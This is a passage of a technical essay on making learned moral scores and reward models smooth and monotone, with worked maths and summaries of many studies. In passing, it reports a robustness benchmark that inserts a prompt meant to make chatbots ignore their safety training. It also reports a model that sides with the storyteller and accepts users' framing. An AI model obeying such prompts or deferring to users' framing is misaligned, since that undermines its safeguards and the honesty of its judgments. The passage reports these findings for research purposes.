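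The bound also helps with options that are new to the model. Suppose $x'$ and $y'$ are new, and their nearest scored neighbours are $x$ and $y$, with $x$ scoring higher. The score of $x'$ is at least $s(x) - L\,d(x,x')$, and the score of $y'$ is at most $s(y) + L\,d(y,y')$. Subtracting gives

$$s(x') - s(y') \ge s(x) - s(y) - L\left[d(x,x') + d(y,y')\right]$$

So the new options must have the same order as their neighbours whenever the gap between the neighbours' scores exceeds $L$ times the summed distances. With $L = 2$ and distances of 0.1 and 0.2, any gap above 0.6 guarantees this. If the gap is 1, the new options' scores differ by at least 0.4, and the model gives $x'$ at least about a 60 percent chance of being preferred.

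This guarantees how the function will order the new options, but guaranteeing that judges will agree requires their opinions to be smooth too. If the true score has Lipschitz constant $L^*$ and the neighbour's learned score is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then the new option's learned score is off by at most $\varepsilon + (L + L^*)\,d(x,x')$. A developer can control only $L$, the learned score's Lipschitz constant.

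The size of $L$ means little by itself, because doubling every score doubles $L$ without changing any ranking. It is more useful to compare how much the score can change over a typical distance with the gaps between the options' scores. Knowing that some $L$ exists is not very informative either. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) points out that reward models built from standard parts are Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but $L$ could still be too large to put a useful limit on the 50-year-old patient's score.

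Papers on training often describe the *loss* as smooth, which is a different property. The gradient of a smooth loss changes gradually as the weights change, so training steps of a suitable size reliably reduce the loss. The logistic loss is smooth in this sense, but the hinge loss is not, because it has a kink at a gap of 1. Whether the loss is smooth doesn't limit how the score varies between options. Suppose a function gives every patient over 60 a score of $w$ and everyone else zero. The logistic loss is smooth in $w$, yet a patient's score jumps when they pass 60.

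### How a label reaches options that nobody compared

A model learns nothing about new options from labels unless it makes some assumption about similarity. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model in which every option has its own score and a prior centred on zero. In training, the prior amounts to the quadratic penalty on scores, which pulls each score towards zero. An option that nobody compared appears in the penalty but not in any label, so its optimal score is exactly zero.

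This can produce absurd predictions. Suppose a survey gives robbery at knifepoint a score of −3 and never mentions robbery at gunpoint. Robbery at gunpoint then scores zero, and the model predicts that 95 percent of judges would call it the less serious crime.

Fageot and colleagues add a second penalty, which grows when similar options have different scores. With a separate score for each option, the full penalty is

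$$\frac{1}{2v}\sum_a s(a)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{pairs } a,b} w_{ab}\,\left(s(a) - s(b)\right)^2$$

Here $v$ is the prior variance, and $w_{ab}$ says how similar options $a$ and $b$ are. If an uncompared option $u$ is similar only to a compared option $c$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s(u) = \frac{v\,w}{1 + v\,w}\; s(c)$$

With a variance of 1 and a similarity weight of 3, the option with no comparisons gets 0.75 of its neighbour's score. For example, robbery at gunpoint would move from 0 to 0.75 of the score for robbery at knifepoint. A weight of 9 would raise the share to 0.9.

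The link also affects the option that people did compare. If an option wins a single comparison and the variance is 1, it scores 0.337 without the similarity penalty. When a link of weight 3 ties it to an uncompared twin, its score falls to 0.207 and the twin scores 0.155. The twin has no labels, so the prior pulls its score towards zero, and the link then lowers the compared option's score too.

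Embeddings can spread labels in a similar way. In an example with YouTube videos, Fageot and colleagues build each video's score from a part shared across its channel and a part specific to the video. A new video starts with its channel's score. A moral survey could group actions in the same way, with categories such as theft or broken promises in place of channels.

They report improved accuracy in their abstract, but their experiments, which use only artificial data, measure the error in the recovered scores, not how many pairs a model orders correctly. In one experiment, with 25 options and 500 comparisons, combining separate scores with a weighted sum of features gave lower error than either alone. In another, with 20 options in 10 categories, giving the model the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error.

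These results show that sharing information helps when the options really do have the assumed structure, since the researchers generated the data from the same kind of model that won. They don't test the similarity penalty at all, because every similarity weight was zero. (Most of the paper is about a theorem on how scores respond to new labels.)

### Other ways to smooth a score

Someone has to choose the similarity weights. A *Gaussian process*, the subject of *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), instead calculates them from the distances between options. It treats the scores as random quantities whose correlation falls as options get further apart, often according to the formula $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance and $\ell$ is a length scale. The correlation is 0.88 for options $\ell/2$ apart and 0.14 for options $2\ell$ apart.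 The similarity penalty is also a Gaussian prior. With two options and a weight of 3, it gives their scores a correlation of 0.75.

A Gaussian process has the advantage of also providing a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and a compared option's score is known to be 2. A new option at distance $\ell$ then has an expected score of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Far from every compared option, the expected score returns to zero and the standard deviation to 1, so a developer can see that the score there is only a guess. The main drawback is that the basic calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of options.

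A developer can limit a neural network's Lipschitz constant by limiting its weights. A network applies operations in sequence, and its constant is at most the product of the operations' constants. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of up to 58, but if each layer's limit is 1.1, the combined limit is 2.6. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) applies such limits to transformers, the type of network behind language models, with up to 145 million parameters. A transformer with a constant below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text, and another with a constant below 2 reached 60 percent on Shakespeare. These results show that tight limits are feasible in language models, but not how the limits would affect a moral score from a reward model.

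Another approach is to protect the embedding. Training on pairwise labels changes the whole network, which can damage what the language model had learned about which texts are alike when there are few labels. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced GRM, which puts no explicit limit on $L$ but keeps training the reward model to generate text while it learns to score.

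The evidence for GRM is mixed. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that it outperforms earlier methods but makes training unstable, and that the results depend heavily on the balance between the two tasks. They also tested GRM on requests from a different source than its training data. As GRM picked the best answer from larger batches, a stronger reward model scored its picks lower, but when they used GRM to train a chatbot, the chatbot's answers improved. Their own method, which trains a shared embedding on both pairwise labels and separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, did better in both tests.

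### Training and testing with reworded options

The most direct way to make a score ignore wording is to train it on different wordings. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used a language model to paraphrase rated chatbot answers. They then trained a reward model to minimise

$$\left(s(x) - r\right)^2 + \alpha\left(s(x) - s(\tilde{x})\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the human rating of an answer $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ is its paraphrase. They set $\alpha$ to 10. With pairwise labels, the pairwise logistic loss could replace the first term.

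Researchers tested ten leading reward models on pairs from RewardBench, altered in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations were paraphrases or typing errors. Others were harsher, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text or inserting a prompt designed to make chatbots ignore their safety training. All ten models lost accuracy. Swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers to maths problems could lower accuracy from above 95 percent to 73 percent.

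| Type of request | Standard training, original text | Standard training, altered text | Trained on paraphrases, original text | Trained on paraphrases, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Coding and maths | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases lowered scores on the original text by 2 to 6 points. It raised scores on altered text by 3 or 4 points, except on safety, the category closest to moral judgment, where scores fell by 2. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety scores fell because their training data had no examples specifically about safety.

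The measure of robustness here is how far accuracy falls when the text changes, and paraphrase training reduced that fall in every category. But a function that gives every option the same score would show no fall at all. Paraphrase training did not consistently help with paraphrases themselves. On safety, the fall in accuracy from paraphrasing alone shrank from 11.8 points to 3.9. On harder chat it barely changed, and on coding and maths it grew slightly, so most of the gain in those categories came from alterations that the training had not used.

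A newer test rewords the request instead of the answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) worded each request in three ways and had 24 reward models rank the same four answers, which differed in style rather than morality. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking all three times in 58 percent of cases. This standard is strict, because swapping two nearly equal answers counts as a failure, but it separates models with similar pairwise accuracy. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four answers at once, had almost the same accuracy as Skywork (69.8 percent against 70.0) but was consistent in only 16 percent of cases. When it scored each answer separately, its consistency rose to 40 percent and its accuracy fell to 58 percent.

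Recent evidence on moral judgments comes from chatbots' verdicts instead of scores. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, no more than the 8.3 percent of cases in which the models gave different verdicts on the same text. However, GPT-4.1 changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts after an edit and only 3.9 percent without one. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, with the story unchanged, changed 22.8 percent.

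In one of these stories, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. The original ends by asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

Other 2026 tests suggest steadier verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), each of five model families kept its verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs, though with so few pairs each rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on questions such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Across 262 reworded prompts, the models showed no reliable change in how often they put the living creature first, but individual answers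 could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

A verdict can change even when the score barely moves. If a system blames someone whenever a score falls below zero, a story that scores 0.05 needs only a small drop to get the opposite verdict. The Reddit results fit this explanation, since verdicts changed most often on stories where a model's verdict already varied between runs, and "no one at fault" changed more often (54 percent) than "other at fault" (9 percent). To measure smoothness, researchers would have to compare the scores before and after rewording, because changed verdicts alone don't show how much the scores moved.

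Consistency doesn't make a judgment right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by rewarding its own moral arguments, which became more decisive and kept its answers when the options were swapped. But it still sided with whichever party told the story in 44 percent of conflicts, compared with 45 percent before training. The rate at which it accepted the user's framing also rose slightly, from 5.2 to 7.5 percent.

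### Which differences should count as distance?

Hendrycks and colleagues found that their pleasantness model gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and the same sentence with "empty" a score of −1.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means an 87 percent chance that a judge would call the first more pleasant. The amount in the cup is the same, so a score for states of the world should not jump here. (A score for how the speaker feels perhaps should, since people who call a cup half empty may be less cheerful.)

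In their example, the score should jump between two sentences that are identical except that one says "an apple" and the other says "a Tide pod".

If distance is the number of changed words, no single $L$ works well for both pairs. Suppose the scores of the two cups should differ by at most 0.1 and those of the two snacks by at least 3. The snacks then have to be at least thirty times as far apart as the cups, but they are only two or three times as far apart in words. A useful distance would have to reflect what happens to the person who eats the capsule, which is much of what the model is supposed to learn.

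The opposite mistake is to choose the distance to match the true moral scores. If we define $d(x,y)$ as the difference between the true scores of $x$ and $y$, then the true score is Lipschitz with $L = 1$, however much it jumps from one sentence to the next. So the claim that morality is smooth is empty unless we define the distance without using the true scores.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) turns the principle of treating like cases alike into a Lipschitz condition, under which two people's chances of each decision, such as getting a loan, may differ by no more than the distance between them. A moral score with Lipschitz constant $L$ meets a version of this condition, because the chances that $x$ and $y$ beat any third option $z$ differ by at most $L\,d(x,y)/4$.

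Hendrycks and colleagues object that the distance in such definitions is arbitrary. Some researchers have proposed learning it from data, but Hendrycks and colleagues knew of no practical system that did so and doubted that the people labelling the data would find the required distances intuitive. Their own test of impartiality uses a more natural question, whether an explanation is a reasonable basis for treating someone differently. Hair colour is not a reasonable basis for a hiring decision, so two applicants who differ only in hair colour should be at distance zero for that decision.

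Answers to questions like that could help define a distance. Paraphrases should be at distance zero too, and the penalty that Wu and colleagues use treats them that way. Contrast pairs should be far apart. The workers who wrote the ETHICS scenarios produced many of these pairs. In one, a woman gets too much change from a clerk and either knowingly leaves with it or instantly returns it. Testing a score only on paraphrases could miss that it is too flat, and testing it only on contrast pairs could miss that it reacts to any change of wording.

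Contrast pairs may be the easier of the two for reward models. The five that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined ordered at least 96 percent of matched short scenarios correctly when the prompt was suitable. But those models had no similarity penalty, and a badly chosen one could undo that success. Suppose a developer links the apple and the capsule with a weight of 3 because the sentences look alike, and keeps the prior variance at 1. A single label in favor of the apple then raises its predicted chance of being preferred from 50 to only 53 percent, compared with 66 percent without the link. With a hundred labels, 99 of them for the apple, the prediction is 91 percent instead of 97. Enough labels can overcome a penalty, but not a fixed limit on $L$ if the distance is wrong.

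### Moral thresholds

Some people think morality has jumps that would remain even with better distances. An operation can be a service to a patient who agrees to it but an assault on one who refuses. Some philosophers also think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but permissible once enough lives are at stake. If the threshold is a thousand lives, adding the thousandth makes the killing permissible, even though that life seems no more valuable than the 999th.

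Consent is easier to handle because a developer can add it to the description as a separate feature, so that agreeing and refusing are far apart even when their descriptions differ by one word. This works for any jump that someone knows about in advance. The step that Cousins and colleagues found between patients with no dependents and patients with one needs no special treatment, because the number of dependents is always a whole number.

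In the thousand-lives case, the verdict can change sharply without a jump in the score. The score gap between killing and not killing can rise gradually with the number of lives and cross zero at the threshold. A gradual rise also fits how people answer surveys. If one judge draws the line at a hundred lives and another at a million, the share who approve will rise gradually, even though each judge switches abruptly.

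But smoothing the score changes the moral view it represents. Someone who accepts killing only to save at least a thousand people may think that killing to save 999 is a grave wrong, whereas a smooth score makes it almost acceptable. Averaging over judges doesn't help if the model is supposed to represent this one person. Its score needs a jump or a very steep slope at a thousand.

A steep slope is often safer in practice than a hard cut-off. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) deals with a similar problem in estimating rewards from indirect feedback. A hard cut-off can turn a small error in an estimated probability into a large error in the reward, so the method uses a short slope instead. If the cut-off is 0.6, the true value 0.61 and the estimate 0.59, a hard cut-off gives no reward when it should give the full reward.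 With a slope spread over a width of 0.2, the error is only a tenth of the full reward. However, the slope gives partial credit to cases just short of the cut-off, which may be unacceptable if the cut-off marks consent.

### Reasons that depend on context

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. A promise is normally a reason to do what was promised, but a promise made at gunpoint may be no reason. If Dancy is right, adding a few words to a description can reverse the effect of everything else in it.

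This is a serious objection to weighted sums, in which a feature always pushes the score in the same direction, but a weaker one to smoothness. Let $p$ be the amount of pleasure, from 0 to 1, and let $c$ run from −1 for a cruel act to 1 for a kind one. The score $s = p \times c$ rises with pleasure when the act is kind and falls with pleasure when it is cruel. It is still Lipschitz, because a small change in either quantity changes the score by at most that amount. A Lipschitz score can therefore reverse a reason's effect if the two contexts are far enough apart.

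Dancy's view makes the distance harder to choose. He doubts that any list of principles could specify in advance which features will matter in every case. If he is right, no one can write down a distance that puts two cases far apart whenever they differ in a morally important way. A model could still learn much of this from examples, as people do, but someone would have to label the cases in which a reason changes direction, because assuming that their scores are close to their neighbours' would give the wrong answer.

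### When one value always comes first

Some people rank their values instead of weighing them against each other. Under a rule such as "women and children first", lower-ranked values matter only when the options tie on the higher ones. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

Mohsin, Kang and colleagues, in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, looked for such rules in the choices of 673 people. Each chose who should get the last life jacket on a crashing plane, based on seven features of the passengers, such as age, health and number of dependents. The choices amounted to 30 pairwise comparisons per person. A learned lexical rule correctly predicted 62 percent of held-out choices, compared with 64 percent for logistic regression and 64 or 65 percent for neural networks.

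Lexical rules did nearly as well as weighing, though no method did very well. Mohsin and colleagues also searched all possible lexical rules for the one that best fitted each person, and these rules matched 80 percent of the choices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because seven features can be put in 5,040 orders and each can count in either direction, which gives 645,120 possible rules to fit 30 comparisons. The order of features in the best rule also agreed only loosely with the importance people said they gave each feature (average rank correlation 0.37).

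The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function, even one that jumps, can represent lexical priorities over quantities that vary continuously. If people have such priorities, no moral score can capture them. For example, suppose each option has a level of safety $x$ and a level of comfort $y$, both ranging continuously from 0 to 1. If people always prefer the safer option and compare comfort only when safety is equal, no score $u(x, y)$ can rank every pair of options as they do.

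For each level of safety, the comfortable option $(x, 1)$ beats the uncomfortable one $(x, 0)$, so its score must be higher, which leaves an interval between the two scores. The interval for a higher level of safety lies entirely above the interval for a lower one, because even the uncomfortable option at the higher level beats the comfortable option at the lower level. The intervals therefore never overlap. Each contains at least one fraction, so we could match every level of safety to a different fraction. But the levels of safety are the real numbers between 0 and 1, and there are more of these than there are fractions, so such a score cannot exist.

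In practice, measurements come in steps, so the proof no longer applies. If safety is recorded to the nearest hundredth, the score $101x + y$ puts every pair in the right order, because one step of safety is worth 1.01 and comfort is worth at most 1. If safety is recorded to the nearest ten-thousandth, the weight has to be 10,001. Getting the probabilities right takes even larger weights. When one option is a single step safer and the other has full comfort, $101x + y$ gives a gap of 0.01, so the model predicts an almost even split, although a person who always puts safety first would have no doubt. The score $920x + 4.6y$ would give the safer option a 99 percent chance, but it is hardly smooth, since it changes by 9.2 points with each hundredth of safety.

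One can also doubt that many people give one continuous quantity absolute priority over another. Someone who put safety before all comfort, however small the difference in risk, would never drive to the cinema. An apparent absolute priority may often be a very large weight, which an ordinary score can represent. This argument is weaker when the priority concerns kinds of act, because a person who refuses to torture anyone for any benefit isn't necessarily committed to avoiding every tiny risk of contributing to torture.

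A system can also respect a lexical priority by comparing options on the first value and using a score only to break ties, rather than putting everything into one number. Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange did this with the number of transplants as the first value.

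## Does the score move the right way when the facts or the labels change?

A smooth score changes slowly, but it can still move in the wrong direction, for example by dropping 0.01 for every extra life saved. Ruling this out requires *monotonicity*, a word researchers use for two properties, either of which can hold without the other. A score is monotone in the facts if it never falls when an option improves in a way that everyone counts as better. A training method is monotone in the labels if a new judgment in favour of an option never lowers that option's score.

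### When the facts improve

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a pleasantness model from RoBERTa-large. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, $101,000 at 14.9, and $101,101 at 11.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 3.7-point gap implies that 98 percent of judges would find winning $100,000 more pleasant than winning $101,101. The pleasantness model also scored "Everyone on Earth died" above "I got into a severe car accident".

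Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as scope insensitivity, the tendency to neglect how large an effect is. That fits the second error better than the first, because a judge who ignored scope would score the three prizes the same, but the model ranked them in reverse. Unlike the money scores, the second error is also partly excusable. The training labels recorded how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it, and a car accident may well hurt more than a sudden death.

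Correct labels on other pairs don't prevent such errors, because the loss has one term for each training pair and none for pairs that nobody labelled. Suppose the labels rank winning $100,000 above winning $1,000, and winning $1,000 above winning $10. Scores of 15, 8 and 3 fit both labels well, whatever score the function gives $101,000. The model has to infer from the text that $101,101 is more than $100,000, and the labels may do little to train it to do this. A smoothness penalty would make the drop smaller but wouldn't rule it out.

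A model can learn the wrong direction even from correct labels. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. A model that predicts success from grades could then learn that 2.7 is better than 3.5. Similarly, if the descriptions of large donations in a moral survey often mention that the donor wanted publicity, judges may reasonably mark those donors down, and the model may learn that giving more is worse.

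### Building the right direction into the model

Wang and Gupta propose to fix the direction in advance. Let $z$ be an input that should only ever help, and let $x$ stand for all the other inputs. The scoring function $f$ must then satisfy

$$f(x, z + \delta) \ge f(x, z) \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0 \text{ and every } x, z$$

Their models add up one curve per input, much like the curves that Cousins and colleagues fitted to kidney choices. Each curve joins 20 points with straight segments, and training adjusts the heights of the points. To keep a curve from falling, the program can replace the heights after each training step with the closest list that never decreases. If three neighbouring heights were 15.2, 14.9 and 11.5, like the prize scores, all three would become 13.87.

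This constraint removes the absurd ranking but leaves the three prizes tied. It prevents the score from falling but doesn't require it to rise, so it doesn't fix scope insensitivity. Even a function that gives every option the same score satisfies the constraint.

Other kinds of model allow the same constraint. A *lattice* stores a value at each point of a grid and interpolates between them, and *Global Optimization Networks* (2022) explains that many such constraints then become simple inequalities between grid values. In an ordinary neural network, the constraint holds if every weight between the chosen input and the output is zero or above and each unit's function is increasing. Raising the input then cannot lower the value of any later unit, including the output.

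Wang and Gupta tested the idea on three datasets. In the first, models used grades and admission test scores to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam. Among students with a test score of 15, an unconstrained neural network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. The second dataset covered 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. The unconstrained model rated people five or six months behind on their bills as less likely to default than people two or three months behind, because it fit noise in the few training examples with long delays. In the third, models predicted which school projects would succeed on a fundraising site, and the constraints prevented them from lowering a project's score because the school was poorer or the project reached more students.

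| Task | Inputs | Measure on test data | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School projects | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School projects | 28 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

(AUC is the chance that a successful project scores above an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

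The constraints barely reduced test accuracy except in the larger credit model, where it fell by 1.2 points. Wang and Gupta attribute this drop to chance because training accuracy hardly changed. But a drop that large would be unusual by chance alone in a test set of about 6,000 people.

The constraints may still matter despite the other results. Unconstrained models tend to go wrong where data are sparse. Few test cases fall there, so the mistakes barely change average accuracy, though the people affected would still notice them. Constraints can also lower accuracy by preventing a model from learning a prejudice in the labels, because the test labels contain the same prejudice.

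### Which principles have a direction?

Wang and Gupta call their constraints deontological, after ethics that judges acts by rules, because each constraint applies to every case rather than to group averages. For example, they suggest that a fine should never decrease as the speeding gets worse, that a juvenile should not get a harsher penalty than an adult for the same crime, and that when two emergency patients are otherwise similar, the one who has waited longer should go first.

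Even if a rule ensures that a poorer school never scores below an otherwise identical richer one, richer schools can have the higher average score because their projects reach more students. Wang and Gupta prove that the rule still limits this gap. If scores are never negative and no kind of project is more than $C$ times as common among richer schools as among poorer ones, the richer schools' average score is at most $C$ times the poorer schools'. In the 28-input model, the largest advantage of richer schools over poorer ones in the rate of favourable predictions fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

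Someone also has to decide which direction is right. Wang and Gupta cite a US transplant policy that gives sicker people a higher score, whereas participants in the kidney survey preferred patients without a history of skin cancer. The policy is based on need, while the participants may have been considering how long the kidney would be of use. Both positions are defensible, and a constraint in either direction would favor one over the other.

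Some features, like pleasure in Dancy's example of the torturer, can make an option better in one case and worse in another. The constraint is safest for quantities such as the number of people rescued, when everything else about the rescue stays the same.

The method is also hard to apply to written scenarios because it needs inputs with a natural order. Wang and Gupta say it doesn't apply directly to photos or voice recordings. A text embedding has thousands of numbers, and no single one is the size of the prize. A developer could extract the amount and feed it in separately, but would also have to delete it from the text, or the unconstrained part of the model could still use it. That is feasible for money and lives but harder for the severity of an injury. The method is easier to use in medicine, where inputs are often measurements. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential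 Learning* (2025) applies such constraints to prostate cancer models whose predictions conflict with doctors' experience.

For text, developers can instead generate extra training pairs that differ only in an amount, and they don't need to collect the labels. This should make errors rarer, but it doesn't rule out errors on amounts that the pairs leave out.

### Do current models still make these errors?

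When recent language models compare two options directly, they rarely prefer saving fewer members of a group to saving more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas and saving one cockroach, then used Thurstone's model to fit a score to each outcome. Within a single religion, species or nationality, the scores rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. These scores pool thousands of choices per model, so they would not reveal an occasional error.

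In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of investments in which one had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. After they corrected for a bias towards the first or second option, all twelve models got a perfect score for preferring the better investment.

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six slightly older models whether to accept money on a user's behalf in return for waiting, walking, hunger or pain. Most decisions moved in the right direction, but some models tended to reject exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting nearby sums. In at least one scenario, all six were reluctant to take money for no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often answered that the offer was suspicious. This isn't obviously a mistake, since people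 distrust free money too. Anyone who finds the offer suspicious doesn't believe that everything else is equal.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models often respond less to the number of people saved when a moral dilemma is presented as an image instead of text. In text, most models became more willing to sacrifice some people as the number saved grew. One model's willingness rose from 0.1 when acting would save one person for every ten lost to 0.6 when it would save ten for every one lost.

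Scoring is harder than the task these models had, because a scoring function rates each option without information about the other. Marks and Vollberg (2026) measured how much this matters in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, then fitted curves in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and if $\rho$ is near zero, the amount hardly affects the rating.

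For the two models studied most closely, $\rho$ was between about 0.16 and 0.20 when each amount had its own prompt, so multiplying the amount by 60 only about doubled the rating. When the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, $\rho$ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the same increase multiplied the rating by 35 to 55. The separate ratings flattened but still rose with the amount, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found a reversal. Some flattening is realistic for money, since people's feelings level off too, but it would be more worrying for lives. A nearly flat score predicts an almost even split between saving 900 people and saving 1,000, although nearly everyone would choose the larger group.

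Rating options together has its own drawback. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third, clearly worse investment shifted how strongly models preferred one of the original two. This can't happen with a function that scores each option separately. None of these studies tests a reward model trained on moral labels, though a simple test would be to score the same rescue with one, two and then three people saved, and check whether the score ever drops.

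### When a new label favours an option

The score of option $a$ can fall when a judge says that $a$ is better than option $b$ and the developer retrains the model with that label included, even though it seems obvious that it should not. Fageot and colleagues show that this can happen even in a very simple model, in the 2025 paper that introduced the similarity penalty described in the previous section.

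The score is a weighted sum of two features. Option $a$ has the embedding (1, 0) and option $b$ has (2, 0), so their scores are $\beta_1$ and $2\beta_1$, where $\beta_1$ is the first weight. The score gap in favour of $a$ is $\beta_1 - 2\beta_1 = -\beta_1$. The only way to widen it is to lower $\beta_1$, and that lowers both scores. With a prior variance of 1 and no other labels, training minimises

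$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1^2 + \log\left(1 + e^{\beta_1}\right)$$

The minimum is at $\beta_1 = -0.40$. Option $a$'s score drops from 0 to −0.40 and $b$'s drops to −0.80, so the model gives the observed label a probability of 60 percent. A third option $c$ with the embedding (0, 1) stays at zero. The options $a$ and $c$ were tied before the label, but $a$ now ranks below $c$, even though the only judgment favoured $a$.

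Whether this is a fault, as Fageot and colleagues treat it, depends on what the feature means. If the first number is how many apples someone steals, a judge who prefers stealing one apple to stealing two has given evidence that stealing apples is bad, so stealing one should rank below an act that involves no theft. If the first number is instead the length of the description, the same calculation pushes $a$ below $c$ for no good reason.

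Under their definition, a method is monotone if, for any starting dataset, the score of $a$ never falls when someone adds comparisons that favour $a$ as strongly as the scale allows, shifts existing comparisons towards $a$, or does both. Voting theorists similarly require that extra support never turn a winner into a loser. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each option is always monotone, but it can't score new options.

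### Embeddings that guarantee monotonicity

For two options with different embeddings $x_a$ and $x_b$, Fageot and colleagues give an exact condition:

$$x_a \cdot x_b \le \min\left(\|x_a\|^2, \|x_b\|^2\right)$$

The dot product on the left multiplies matching entries and adds the results. $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of an embedding's squared entries. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so the condition fails. Two embeddings with the same $\|x\|$ always satisfy the condition.

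With more options, the other comparisons in the dataset also affect whether the score moves the right way. Fageot and colleagues prove that it does if the options have *diffusion embeddings*, whatever the labels and similarity weights. To check for these, we add a positive number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the matrix of dot products between all the options, then invert the matrix. For every $\lambda$, the inverse must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each row must have a positive sum. The embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 0) fail this test because the second row's sum is negative whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.

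The proof has a physical interpretation in which scores are temperatures. A label favouring $a$ over $b$ acts as a heat pump from $b$ to $a$. Heat flows between options that are similar or that judges have compared, and some leaks away because the prior pulls every score towards zero. The cooling at $b$ can reach $a$ only through these links, so it can't outweigh the heat delivered directly to $a$.

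Fageot and colleagues make this precise with a random walk that moves between linked options until it stops. The effect of the label on $a$ has the same sign as the probability that a walk starting at $a$ stops at $a$, minus the probability that a walk starting at $b$ stops at $a$. The second probability can't be larger, because a walk from $b$ must first reach $a$, and from there it has the same chances as a walk that started at $a$. With two options, a prior variance of 1 and a similarity weight of 3, the walk moves to the other option three times out of four and otherwise stops, so the probabilities are 57 and 43 percent.

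The guarantee holds when the embedding places each option in one category and each option also has a small score of its own. It can fail when categories overlap. Suppose the embedding records whether an act involves lying and whether it involves theft, so a lie is (1, 0), a lie that covers up a theft is (1, 1), and a theft is (0, 1). Judges have already compared every pair about equally often, and a new label prefers the plain lie to the lie with the theft. This lowers the weight for theft. The weight for lying also falls a little, because earlier comparisons between lying and stealing limit how far apart those two scores can move. For a small change, the three scores fall in the ratio 1 to 4 to 3. The plain lie's score therefore falls after a judgment in its favour, although it rises relative to the other two.

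Fageot and colleagues also drew embeddings at random, for 2 to 15 options with 1 to 15 features each, and checked how often they guaranteed monotonicity. Failures were much more common with many options and few features. For two options, embeddings drawn from a normal distribution meet the paper's exact conditions for monotonicity half the time with one feature and 71 percent of the time with two. For three options with one feature, they practically never do, because at least two of the three feature values have the same sign and differ in size.

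A reward model with 4,096 features and tens of thousands of scored answers also has more options than features, so it would probably fail, though the experiment tested only far smaller sizes. Giving each option its own score alongside the features helps, and for any fixed set of comparisons, a large enough share of separate scores restores the guarantee. But less of what the model learns then carries over to new options.

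### A weaker guarantee for neural networks

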